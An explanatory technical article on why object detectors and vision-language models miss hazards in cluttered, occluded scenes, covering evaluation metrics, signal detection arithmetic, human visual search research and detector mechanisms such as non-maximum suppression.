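# Why AI perception systems lose accuracy in complex scenes with overlapping hazards

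## What do perception systems do, and how is their accuracy measured?

A perception system is software that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into statements about what is present and where. Carmakers use these systems to detect pedestrians, building firms use them to spot workers without helmets, and researchers are testing them in laboratories and on drones over disaster areas. A system that does well on a photograph of one gas cylinder against a plain wall often misses or mislabels objects when the photograph shows thirty of them, some half hidden and several dangerous. The problem affects both object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object, and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text.

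One photograph of a cluttered workshop can show how both work. A bench grinder stands next to an open can of solvent. A gas cylinder behind a trolley is not chained to the wall. A cable runs across the walkway, and two workers stand so close together that one partly covers the other.

### The workshop in an object detector

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the detector's task as finding every instance of a "predefined set of classes" in an image. For each instance, the detector returns a box (position, width and height), a class, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the workshop, for example, it might return a box with the class "person" and a confidence score of 0.91.

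A neural network first turns the pixels into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds numbers describing nearby edges, textures and shapes. In Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, a second small network slides over the grid and commonly tries nine template boxes at each position, in three sizes and three proportions. It scores whether each template contains an object of any kind, and shifts and stretches the template to fit the object. This yields thousands of candidate boxes, and dozens may overlap the grinder alone.

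Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next-highest remaining box. A few hundred candidates remain, and the last stage gives each one a class and a final position. Zhao, Wan and Chan (2025) point out in *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* that NMS can also delete a correct box around a second real object in a crowd.

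Other designs skip some of these steps. The original YOLO detector of 2016 divided the image into 7 × 7 cells and predicted two boxes per cell, so it could return at most 98 boxes, however full the workshop was. Each cell also had only one set of class probabilities, so if one cell contained the centres of both the grinder and the solvent can, YOLO could name only one of the two kinds of object. Later versions removed this class limit. Some newer detectors start from a set of learned "queries", and training penalises two queries that detect the same object. *Dense Object Detection Based on De-homogenized Queries* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a network learns to avoid duplicates without a separate suppression step.

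With any design, someone has to choose a confidence threshold, and the software discards boxes that score below it. The half-hidden cylinder may well get a box with a score of 0.3, which counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.25 but as a miss at 0.5.

### The workshop in a vision-language model

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a VLM as having three parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder cuts the photograph into small square patches, for example 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. It then shares information between patches, so the numbers for a patch of grey metal also reflect the cylinder around it. The resulting lists are visual tokens. A token is the unit a language model processes; in text, it is a word or a piece of one.

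The number of visual tokens limits how much detail reaches the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 tokens. Each token therefore covers 56 × 56 pixels. If the cylinder is 40 pixels wide in the photograph, its valve, the bare wall bracket beside it and the corner of the trolley could all end up in one token.

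The model then combines the visual tokens with the user's text, such as a request to list the hazards in the picture. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the image tokens come before the text tokens. The model generates its answer one token at a time, basing each token on the image, the request and the answer so far. Standard training rewards the model for predicting the correct next token, but doesn't separately reward it for preserving what the visual tokens originally encoded about the image.

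The answer might mention a cable on the floor and a gas cylinder behind a trolley but leave out the solvent. An operator who suspects that a detector is missing things can lower its threshold to see lower-confidence boxes, but with a plain text answer, the operator can only ask again. The two families have begun to merge. The model in the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same encoding to write text and mark regions of the image, and each special token in its answer produces an outline.

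### Why a hazard is harder to define than an object

An object can be a hazard because of how it is secured or where it lies. A gas cylinder is a hazard if it isn't chained in place, but a tight box around the cylinder may not include the spot where the chain should be. A cable is a hazard when it crosses a walkway, but not when it is coiled on a hook. A developer can add "unsecured cylinder" to the list of classes, but annotators then have to label such cylinders in thousands of photographs, and they need a rule for whether one strap or a wheeled cradle counts as securing a cylinder.

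Even labelling pedestrians requires rules of this kind. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) had annotators mark statues, mannequins, posters and reflections in street scenes as regions to ignore, where a detection counts as neither right nor wrong. In *Pedestrian Detection*, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues gave doubtful figures a separate label, "Person?". Hazards probably have many more borderline cases than pedestrians do, so a score for finding hazards depends more heavily on who labelled the data.

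"Overlapping hazards" can mean two things. Hazards may overlap in the image, as when a stack of unstable boxes hides the cylinder from the camera. Moving the camera removes this overlap without changing the danger. Hazards may also combine to create a danger that neither poses alone, as when sparks from the grinder ignite vapour from the solvent. These hazards need not overlap in the image, since sparks and vapour both travel. A detector could box the grinder and the can perfectly and still miss the fire risk, unless a later step relates the two.

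### Recall, precision and F1

Suppose the annotators list ten hazards in the workshop. A system makes ten reports. Eight are right and two are false alarms, so it has found eight hazards and missed two.

Recall is the share of real hazards that the system finds, here 8/10 = 0.8. The miss rate is the rest, 0.2. Precision is the share of reports that are right, here also 8/10 = 0.8. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which again gives 0.8. The three measures agree only because misses and false alarms happen to be equal in number. Two other systems on the same photograph show how they come apart:

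| System | Found, of 10 | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

B and C have the same F1 score, but B missed five hazards, while C found every hazard and raised ten false alarms. The two systems are very different for a safety officer, and F1 alone doesn't show the difference.

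Researchers often test VLMs with questions that have fixed answers and report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. That figure means little without the score expected from guessing, which is about 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions and about 25% on questions with four options.

### When is a box right?

A detector's box rarely matches the annotator's box exactly, so the test needs a tolerance. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If two 100 × 100 pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, for an IoU of 0.67. At an offset of 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33. The usual threshold for a match is 0.5. Dollár and colleagues tested sixteen older pedestrian detectors and found that changing the threshold made little difference below about 0.6, but measured miss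 rates rose quickly above that.

Each real object can match only one box. Under the rules of TU Delft's EuroCity Persons benchmark, if several boxes fit the same pedestrian, the one with the highest score counts as correct and the others count as false alarms. A detector therefore loses precision if it suppresses too few duplicates, but it loses recall if it suppresses too many boxes.

Recall, precision and F1 describe a detector at one confidence threshold, while average precision (AP) covers the whole range of thresholds. To calculate AP, the tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes roughly the area under the curve. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) reports the two common versions, one with the IoU pass mark at 0.5 (AP50) and one averaged over ten pass marks from 0.50 to 0.95.

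The choice of version can nearly halve a score. On the COCO benchmark of everyday photographs, YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector from 2020, scores 42.0% on the first version and 22.0% on the second. *Zephyron* (2026), a design proposal for a reconnaissance rover, quotes both figures and cautions that neither shows whether the detector would find a person in dust, debris or poor light. According to the table in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*, COCO's scoring rules also allow separate AP figures by object size, with "small" meaning an area under 32 × 32 pixels. Distant hazards often fall in that group.

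Pedestrian-detection researchers mostly prefer the log-average miss rate, where lower is better. The tester adjusts the detector's threshold to produce nine false-alarm rates, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image, and records the miss rate at each. The score is the average of the nine miss rates, which TU Delft's formula calculates as a geometric mean. Papers abbreviate the measure as MR, mMR, MR-2 or LAMR. Dollár and colleagues favour it for cars because drivers will tolerate only a limited number of false alarms, however many people are in the street.

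AP and log-average miss rate can give opposite impressions of the same detector. On CrowdHuman, a test set of crowd photographs, Huang and colleagues report that their 2025 model has an AP of 93.6%, which makes the task seem nearly solved, but a log-average miss rate of 39.2%. The miss rate is calculated only from settings with at most one false alarm per image, which is a demanding standard for crowded scenes. In a photograph of 23 people, a detector that finds 20 of them and raises one false alarm has already reached that limit, even though its precision is 95%.

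This complicates comparisons between busy and quiet scenes. For example, a detector whose precision is always 0.9 makes two false alarms per image where it finds 18 people per image. That is outside the permitted range, so the tester must raise the threshold and accept more misses. Where the detector finds about two people per image, it makes 0.2 false alarms, well inside the range. Some of the gap in log-average miss rate between a dense test set and a sparse one can therefore come from the metric's use of false alarms per image.

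### Measuring complexity and occlusion

The simplest measure of scene complexity is the number of objects. *CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 22.6 people per image for its own dataset and 6.47 for the training images of CityPersons. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 7 for CityPersons, which matches their total of 35,016 people in 5,000 images. The number varies widely between images, and about 8% of the CityPersons training images contain 20 or more people. CrowdHuman is crowded by design, because its makers collected about 60,000 photographs from web searches and discarded those with few people or little overlap.

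Counting the objects in an image requires a list of what qualifies as an object. Some researchers instead count segments, which are the regions of similar colour or texture that a program divides the image into. A segment count includes clutter nobody has named, such as offcuts on a workshop floor, but a patterned wall can raise the count without making anything harder to find.

Neither count measures the spacing between objects, which matters a great deal in human vision. People have trouble recognising an object at the edge of their sight when others are close to it, an effect called crowding. According to *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*, recognition recovers once the neighbours are farther away than about 0.4 to 0.5 times the target's distance from the point of gaze. For a letter 10 degrees off-centre, that means 4 to 5 degrees. The cause is still in dispute. Cicchini, D'Errico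 and Burr (2024) argue in *Color crowding considered as adaptive spatial integration* that crowding comes from an efficient use of regularities in natural scenes, whereas the classical view is that it is a bottleneck. The parallel with software is loose, because a person can look straight at the object.

For machines, the nearest equivalent of spacing is the number of overlapping pairs. Shao and colleagues count the pairs of people in each image whose full-body boxes have an IoU above 0.5. CrowdHuman averages 2.40 such pairs per image and CityPersons 0.32, a more than sevenfold difference, although CrowdHuman has only three and a half times as many people per image.

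Occlusion occurs when one object hides part or all of another. To measure it, annotators draw one box around the visible part of the hidden object and another around the whole object, estimating the extent of the part they can't see. The occlusion level is one minus the ratio of the visible box's area to the full box's area. If the rear worker in the workshop has a full box of 60 × 150 pixels and only the upper 60 × 90 pixels are visible, 40% of that worker is hidden.

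The names for these levels differ between datasets. Dollár and colleagues call occlusion of 1% to 35% partial and 35% to 80% heavy. Shao and colleagues reserve "heavy" for more than 70%, so the rear worker is heavily occluded under the first scheme and partially occluded under the second. Many headline scores exclude such cases. The standard "reasonable" setting for CityPersons covers only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and no more than 35% hidden, so a detector could fail on every worker behind a trolley without lowering that score.

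CrowdHuman and CityPersons differ in source as well as crowding. CrowdHuman's images come from web searches, while CityPersons' images come from a car driving through cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Distribution shift is a difference like this between the data developers used to train or first test a system and the data it processes later. It can lower a system's score even when the new scenes are no busier than the old ones.

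## How does the number of hazards alone change the score?

Adding hazards to a scene can lower a perception system's score even when the system detects each object as well as before. Suppose a system finds each hazard in the workshop with probability 0.95, whatever else is in the photograph. If each find is independent of the others, its list of hazards is complete with probability p^k, where p is the chance of finding one hazard and k is the number of hazards. The list is complete 95% of the time with one hazard, about 60% with ten (0.95^10), and about 21% with thirty.

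The system misses one hazard in twenty whether it scores 0.95 or 0.21. The score falls only because a list must be complete to count as right.

### Any hazard, each hazard or every hazard

Different uses call for different ways of marking the same output. An alarm that stops work on a building site only has to react to any one of the hazards present. An inspector who wants to clear an area for entry needs every hazard on the list. Recall lies between the two, because it credits each hazard separately. For a weaker system that finds each hazard independently with p = 0.6, the three scores are:

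| What counts as success | Formula | 1 hazard | 3 hazards | 10 hazards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding any hazard | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 0.60 | 0.936 | 0.9999 |
| Finding each hazard (recall) | p | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Finding every hazard | p^k | 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.006 |

The "any" formula subtracts the chance of missing every hazard from 1. With three hazards, that chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the chance of finding at least one is 0.936. As hazards are added, the same system therefore seems to improve, stay level or get much worse, depending on the row.

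The average difficulty of the hazards isn't enough to predict the bottom row. If a system always finds nine of the ten hazards and finds the tenth half the time, its recall is still 0.95, but its list is complete in only 50% of photographs, not 60%.

### When misses come together

Real misses are rarely independent, because dust on the lens or poor light makes all the hazards in a photograph harder to find. Suppose half the photographs are clear, with p = 0.9, and half are murky, with p = 0.3. The average is still 0.6. With three hazards, the chance of finding all of them is (0.9^3 + 0.3^3) / 2 = 0.378, compared with 0.216 in the table. The chance of finding at least one falls from 0.936 to 0.828, because the system often misses all three in a murky photograph.

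Missing one hazard can also rule out missing another. If NMS always deletes exactly one of two correct boxes around a pair of overlapping workers, the detector's probability of finding at least one worker is 1, and its probability of finding both is 0. If the detections were independent, with the same recall of 0.5, those probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.25.

For the system with p = 0.95 and ten hazards, these two kinds of dependence could raise the chance of a complete list to 0.95, if the system misses either everything or nothing in a photograph, or lower it to 0.50, if it never misses more than one hazard per photograph. The 0.60 from p^k is a reference point between these limits. Recall is 0.95 in all of these cases, which makes it the safest of the three scores for comparing quiet and busy scenes, provided that the tester also tracks false alarms.

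### Harmless objects raise false alarms

A cluttered workshop contains far more harmless objects than hazards, and each harmless object can trigger a false alarm. If a scene has 100 harmless objects and no hazards, and the system wrongly flags each object 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With ten harmless objects, it is about 10%.

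Precision also depends on the mix of hazards and harmless objects. If the hundred harmless objects in each scene produce one false alarm on average and the system finds 90% of hazards, precision over many scenes is 47% (0.9 / 1.9) with one hazard per scene and 90% (9 / 10) with ten. The system looks better with more hazards, even though its detection and false alarm rates are the same.

Most operators would not accept false alarms in 63% of safe scenes. They would raise the confidence threshold, and the system would then miss more real hazards. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions based on noisy evidence, predicts how many more it would miss.

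In the theory, the system's response to each location is a single number, its evidence for a hazard, which varies between occasions because of noise. In this example, the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless objects and on 3 for hazards. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), so here d′ = 3. The system raises an alarm wherever the evidence exceeds a threshold, and the operator accepts a false alarm in 5% of safe scenes.

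With one location, the threshold that a harmless object exceeds 5% of the time is 1.64. This is 1.36 below the centre of the hazard curve, so 91% of the curve lies above it and the system finds 91% of hazards.

With 100 locations, the operator still wants 95% of safe scenes to raise no alarm, which now requires all 100 harmless objects to stay below the threshold. If a is the false-alarm rate for one object and the noise is independent between locations, then (1 − a)^100 = 0.95. Taking the hundredth root gives 1 − a = 0.99949, so a is 0.051%, or about one in 1,950. The threshold that gives this rate is 3.28. The centre of the hazard curve, at 3, is now below the threshold, so only 39% of the curve lies above it.

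| Locations | Permitted false-alarm rate per location | Threshold | Hazards found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 2.57 | 67% |
| 30 | 0.17% | 2.93 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.051% | 3.28 | 39% |

d′ is 3 in every row of the table, so the system separates a hazard from a harmless object equally well throughout, yet recall falls by more than half. If the operator had left the threshold at 1.64, recall would have stayed at 91%, but 99.4% of safe scenes with 100 objects would have triggered a false alarm.

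A tester who only records whether the system raised an alarm somewhere in the scene would get a slightly better figure for 100 locations, 42% instead of 39%. In the additional cases, the system missed the hazard but flagged something harmless.

Stronger evidence prevents most of the loss. At d′ = 4.5, the share of hazards found falls from 99.8% with one location to 89% with 100. To keep the original 91% with 100 locations, the system would need a d′ of about 4.6.

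The log-average miss rate includes the same effect. For example, a limit of 0.05 false alarms per image allows each of 100 harmless objects a rate of 0.05%, almost exactly the rate in the last row. For a real detector, though, the number of candidate boxes is a poor guide to the number of locations. Errors in boxes around the same object tend to be related, which concentrates false alarms in fewer scenes. The true loss is therefore usually smaller than the loss calculated by treating thousands of boxes as independent.

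### The same calculation in human visual search

Psychologists have long argued over how to interpret a decline in performance as the number of objects grows. In a visual search experiment, people look for a target among other items, called distractors, and the total number of items is the set size. In 1980 Treisman and Gelade proposed that people can detect a single feature, such as a tilt, across the whole display at once, but must attend to items one at a time to find a combination of features. On that view, search that slows as items are added indicates limited capacity.

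In the 1990s John Palmer and colleagues measured accuracy instead of time. They showed displays too briefly for people to move their eyes and varied the number of distractors. Eckstein, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *A signal detection model predicts the effects of set size*, describe these experiments and the model that fitted them. The person sees two displays and has to choose the one that contains the target. Every item produces a noisy response, and the person picks the display with the highest single response. The probability of a correct choice with n items per display is:

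P = ∫ [g(x − d′) G(x)^(n−1) + (n − 1) g(x) G(x)^(n−2) G(x − d′)] G(x)^n dx

Here g is the height of the bell curve at x, and G is the share of the curve below x. The first term in the square brackets covers the case where the target gives the highest response in its display. The second covers the case where a distractor beside the target gives the highest response, so the person chooses the right display for the wrong reason. The final factor, G(x)^n, is the chance that all n items in the other display give lower responses.

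Eckstein and colleagues calculate that, at d′ = 3, 98.3% of choices are correct with one item per display, 91.5% with 11 and 86.4% with 31. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy falls less than in the workshop example because this task doesn't require false alarms to stay below 5%. At d′ = 4.5, accuracy is still 98.7% with 31 items.

The model therefore predicts that crowded displays reduce accuracy in hard searches but barely affect easy ones, without any switch between kinds of attention. *Visual Search and Attention* (Verghese, 2001) gives the example of searching for a line tilted by 45 degrees. Among vertical lines, the predicted accuracy is 0.998 with eight items and 0.996 with 32. Among lines tilted almost as much as the target, it falls from 0.923 with one item to 0.778 with eight and 0.680 with 32.

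Palmer's results for brightness, colour, size and orientation fitted this pattern. In *The psychophysics of visual search*, Palmer, Verghese and Pavel (2000) also compared the theory with experiments that varied the number of targets, the mixture of distractors and other conditions. They concluded that it could account for simple searches without assuming any limit on capacity.

However, the evidence also includes more complex searches. *Signal detection evidence for limited capacity in visual search* (Palmer, Fencsik and colleagues, 2011, led by a different Palmer) compared a search for a simple feature with a search for a "2" among "5"s, matching the two tasks for average accuracy over displays of one to eight items. If capacity were unlimited in both tasks, accuracy should have declined at similar rates as items were added. Instead, people did better on the digit search than on the feature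 search with one item, and worse with eight. This crossover is hard to explain with at least one class of model that has no capacity limit.

Another test uses thresholds, the smallest differences between target and distractors that people can reliably detect. According to *Set-size effects for sampled shapes*, models with only decision noise predict that the threshold rises with the number of items at a slope of about 0.20 to 0.35 on logarithmic scales, so doubling the items would raise the threshold by 15% to 27%. Models with limited capacity predict a slope of about 1, so doubling the items would double the threshold. The experiments gave a slope of 1.1 for randomly oriented elements, but the limited-capacity models failed for aligned and parallel ones.

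The baseline also depends on the task. *Comparing integration rules in visual search* reports that choosing the highest response explains how people detect a target tilted in a known direction. When the target may tilt either way and people must name the direction, their accuracy falls much more as set size grows than that rule predicts. Identifying the type of hazard may likewise need a different baseline from detecting whether one is present.

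Zhang and Geisler (2025), in *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, found that people searching brief displays did slightly better than a baseline calculated for the best possible observer when locations are treated as independent. This is partly because noise is correlated across locations, so an observer can, in principle, cancel some of the shared noise by comparing one location with another.

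Adding items to a display usually changes more than their number. Moreland, Palmer and Boynton (2021), in *A major role for retrieval and/or comparison in the set-size effects*, point out that the items also get closer together, which causes crowding, and that a more varied set of distractors makes search harder. To avoid these changes, they kept two striped patches on the screen throughout and used a cue to tell participants whether one or both were relevant. The 12 participants had to detect whether a patch had turned by 90 degrees between two displays.

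In a further experiment, a cue after the second display told people which patch to judge, so they no longer had to combine two noisy comparisons into one answer. Two patches were still harder than one, which means that combining comparisons couldn't explain the loss. When the cue came between the two displays, the loss was much smaller. This suggests that people had seen and stored both patches but had trouble retrieving or comparing them, so a loss beyond the baseline isn't necessarily a loss of perception.

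### Missed second findings in radiology

Radiologists have worried for more than 50 years that finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss another. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review the evidence for this effect, which has gone by both names in their title, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. The older name reflects the idea that radiologists who find something are satisfied and stop looking. This would be an effect of the number of abnormalities itself, because the chance of finding the second would fall when the first was present.

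The effect of the number of hazards is hard to measure because a common method can show a drop in accuracy even when the targets don't affect each other. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, give an example with two targets that people find 65% and 90% of the time when each is alone. If the finds are independent, people find both in 0.65 × 0.90 = 58.5% of displays and only the easier one in 0.35 × 0.90 = 31.5%. Researchers commonly looked only at displays where people found the easier target first. Suppose that is the order in 80% of the double finds, or 46.8% of all displays. The apparent rate for the harder target is then 46.8 / (46.8 + 31.5), or about 60%. This is five points below the true 65% (the paper gives six) because the method discards the displays in which people found the harder target first.

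After correcting for this, Becker and colleagues found that apparent effects in two of their own experiments disappeared. In a third dataset, from another group, the effect remained, at about half its original size.

The effect also appeared in a recent experiment with a cleaner design. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each scene came in three otherwise identical versions, with an obvious face, a faint face or both. The 60 participants, who had no radiology training, found the faint face in 58.3% of scenes when it was alone and in 48.1% when the obvious face was also there. They found the obvious face 95% of the time, whether or not the faint face was there. If they had found the two faces independently, they would have found both in 0.583 × 0.95 = 55% of the two-face scenes, but they did so in only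 47%.

Eighteen radiologists showed a larger drop on the same task, from 68.5% to 50.0%. The sample is small, and forest scenes differ from X-rays, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a clinic.

Stopping early was a substantial part of the cause. Untrained participants who missed the faint face had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds when it was alone, but only 12.8 seconds when they had found the obvious one. Those who kept looking longer after a first find tended to lose less accuracy, although the correlation was modest. Earlier studies disagree about whether early stopping is a cause. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats the idea as refuted, largely because radiologists in an older study missed more without spending less time on the image. Hollingworth and colleagues reply that total time includes the time spent on the first finding, so it can hide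 a shorter search for the second.

An object detector scores all its candidate boxes whether or not one of them contains a hazard, so it has no direct equivalent of stopping early. A VLM that lists hazards could end the list too soon, and VLMs may have capacity limits of their own.

### Telling arithmetic from a loss of perception

Suppose a system lists every hazard in 90% of photographs with one hazard but in only 20% of those with ten. If it still had a 90% chance of finding each hazard, independently of the others, it would list all ten in 0.90^10, or 35%, of photographs. The number of hazards alone would therefore account for 55 of the 70 percentage points lost. Under the same assumption of independence, a score of 20% would mean that the chance of finding each hazard had fallen from 90% to about 85%.

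Without independence, the 20% says very little. If the system misses all ten hazards in the other 80% of photographs, its recall is 0.20. If it misses just one in each, its recall is 0.92, slightly better than before. Readers can only tell these cases apart if the study reports:

- whether success means finding any, each or every hazard, with recall given separately for each number of hazards
- how often the system finds each kind of hazard alone, and how often it finds several together, including all double finds regardless of order
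- how many harmless objects the scenes contain, and the false-alarm rate both per object and per scene
- the confidence threshold, and whether it stayed the same or changed to limit false alarms
- the size, spacing and occlusion of the hazards in quiet and busy scenes, since these often change with the number of objects.

With the false-alarm figures, a reader can compare the result with the signal detection baseline. In the workshop example, a system with an unchanged d′ of 3 should find 39% of hazards among 100 locations. If it found only 10%, and the noise was independent and the false-alarm rate per scene was still 5%, then d′ would have dropped to about 2, a real loss in the system's ability to tell a hazard from a harmless object.

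A more direct test is to photograph the same unchained cylinder alone and then with other objects around it, without moving the camera or covering the cylinder. The tester can compare the detector's confidence scores for the cylinder in the two photographs, or mark the cylinder in each and ask a VLM only about it. Neither comparison requires the system to search the rest of the scene, so the number of possible false alarms elsewhere can't explain a difference.

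## Why do object detectors miss hidden and crowded objects?

Detectors miss people in a crowd more often than people who stand apart. *Detection in Crowded Scenes* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) measured the difference on the 4,370 validation images of CrowdHuman. It counted a person as crowded if their box overlapped someone else's with an IoU above 0.5. By that definition, 20,816 of the 99,481 people were crowded. A standard detector of the Faster R-CNN family found 64.9% of the crowded people and 85.0% of the others. Both figures are recall at the same confidence threshold, so the number of people in the picture alone can't explain the gap.

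The detector missed 7,311 crowded people and 11,785 others. The gap in detection rates accounts for only about 22% of these misses. If the detector had found crowded people as often as the rest, it would have missed about 4,200 fewer people. The 11,785 others can include partly hidden people, because two boxes may overlap substantially without reaching an IoU of 0.5.

### Fewer visible pixels

A worker partly hidden behind a trolley gives the detector fewer pixels, and the hidden parts may include the most recognisable ones. In *Repulsion Loss*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2017) studied how this affected a Faster R-CNN detector on CityPersons. They used the "reasonable" validation set of 1,579 pedestrians, which excludes anyone more than 35% hidden, and counted the 810 who were at least 10% hidden as occluded. The log-average miss rate was 14.6% for the whole set and 18.6% for the occluded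 group.

Occluded pedestrians made up 51% of the set and about 60% of the misses, so the detector missed them roughly 1.4 times as often as the others. The difference is modest partly because the set excludes the hardest cases. *DETR for Crowd Pedestrian Detection* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists a log-average miss rate of 56.9% on heavily occluded CityPersons pedestrians for the improved detector from the 2017 work. Chu and colleagues list 11.6% for the same method on the reasonable set, though with enlarged images.

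In the 2017 analysis, the detector missed occluded pedestrians who were close to another pedestrian about as often as those behind cars or street furniture. Nearly 60% of the occluded pedestrians it missed were close to another pedestrian, with an IoU of at least 0.1 between their boxes, but so were 59% of all occluded pedestrians (479 of 810).

At a lower confidence threshold, however, the detector missed crowded pedestrians about 1.6 times as often as other occluded ones. Crowding accounted for 60.7% of the missed occluded pedestrians when Wang and colleagues allowed 100 false alarms across the 500 images, and 69.2% when they lowered the threshold to allow 500. Lowering the threshold recovers boxes with weak scores, but not the correct boxes that NMS deletes in crowds.

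### Texture and outline

How well a detector recognizes an object from its visible part depends on the features it uses. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 neural networks in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the fine detail but destroyed the usual outline. The networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes, and no network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions.

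Older networks had the same weakness. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues broke up the overall shape of objects while keeping local features. Human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead made small changes along the contour, people still recognized the objects easily, while the networks failed.

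*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that shading and internal contours also convey shape, so silhouettes test only part of it. These tests also measured how well objects were recognised, not how well they were found in a crowd.

Reliance on texture could help a detector in some scenes and hurt it in others. A visible patch of orange jacket may be enough to label a half-hidden worker as a person. But if six workers in identical jackets stand in a row, the texture continues from one to the next and gives little information about where each worker ends. The detector may then report a person with high confidence but put the box in the wrong place.

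### Small objects at a distance

Distance has much the same effect as occlusion, because it also reduces the number of pixels that show the object. *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (Do and Pham, 2026) describes how the detector YOLOv8 takes a 640 × 640 pixel image and makes predictions on grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells. A cell in the finest grid covers 8 × 8 pixels, and one in the coarsest covers 32 × 32.

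CityPersons photographs are 2,048 pixels wide. If the software shrinks one to 640, a pedestrian in it shrinks from 50 pixels tall to about 16, or two cells of the finest grid. If a parked car hides the pedestrian's lower half, one cell is left. The same occlusion would leave a nearby pedestrian with dozens of cells, so distance and occlusion together make a pedestrian harder to detect than either does alone.

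Larger input images help but require more computation. Developers can also use a finer grid. The standard version of the 2017 team's network reduced the image too far to locate small pedestrians, so the team changed it to make each cell of the final feature map cover an area of 8 by 8 pixels.

### Two people in one box

Crowding also creates problems unrelated to how many pixels are visible. Suppose two workers have boxes 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels high, with the second box 30 pixels to the right of the first. A template box halfway between them is 15 pixels from each and has an IoU of 0.74 with both.

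During training, detectors of this type usually assign each template to the real object it overlaps most. The network must therefore learn to return the left worker for a template 5 pixels left of the midpoint, and the right worker for one 5 pixels right of it. The two templates share 90% of their pixels, so their features are nearly identical, and Chu and colleagues argue that producing different answers from them is intrinsically difficult. Their example is a knife and fork lying together, with almost the same box around each.

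Detectors that don't use template boxes have a similar problem. Many are trained to predict each person from a point near the centre of that person's box. Lin and colleagues show that when someone else stands in front, this point lies on the front person's body. The network therefore learns to predict the hidden person partly from the appearance of the visible one.

Detectors often misplace boxes in crowds. Wang and colleagues found that predicted boxes shifted from the intended pedestrian towards a neighbour, or enclosed two pedestrians together. Boxes that overlapped at least two real pedestrians made up about 20% of all false alarms, and the detector tended to give them high confidence. Crowding therefore lowers a detector's precision as well as its recall.

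Standard training penalises the distance between a predicted box and its target, but adds no penalty when the box moves onto a neighbouring person. The repulsion loss adds a penalty of −ln(1 − x), where x is the share of the neighbour's true box that the predicted box covers, with a straight line replacing the curve above a chosen cut-off. The penalty is 0.22 when the box covers 20% of the neighbour and 0.69 when it covers 50%. The loss divides the overlap by the neighbour's area alone, rather than using IoU, because the network could reduce an IoU-based penalty by making its own box bigger. Another term pushes apart predicted boxes that have different targets.

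This can't remove the conflict entirely. A perfect box around the left worker covers 70% of the right worker's box, so the new term penalises even a correct prediction, and training has to balance the two pressures.

Zhao and colleagues instead assign targets differently. When two candidate boxes fit the left worker equally well, their method favours the one that overlaps the right worker less. The network then learns each person from the positions that are easiest to tell apart.

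### How suppression deletes a real person

Even if the network draws both workers' boxes perfectly, NMS may delete one. The boxes are 30 pixels apart, so they share 70 × 200 = 14,000 pixels and together cover 26,000, for an IoU of 0.54. That exceeds the usual threshold of 0.5, so NMS treats the lower-scoring box as a duplicate and deletes it. If the workers stood 40 pixels apart, the boxes would share 12,000 pixels out of 28,000, for an IoU of 0.43, and NMS would keep both.

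When two boxes of equal size are side by side, the height cancels out and their IoU is (w − s) / (w + s), where w is the width and s is the sideways shift between them. The IoU reaches 0.5 when the shift is a third of the width. If two people stand closer together than that, NMS with a threshold of 0.5 can't keep both boxes, however good the network is.

Misplaced boxes widen the zone in which the detector misses a worker. At a shift of 40 pixels, the detector keeps both workers' boxes only if they are placed accurately. If each box is 5 pixels too close to the other, the shift falls to 30 pixels and the detector discards one of them.

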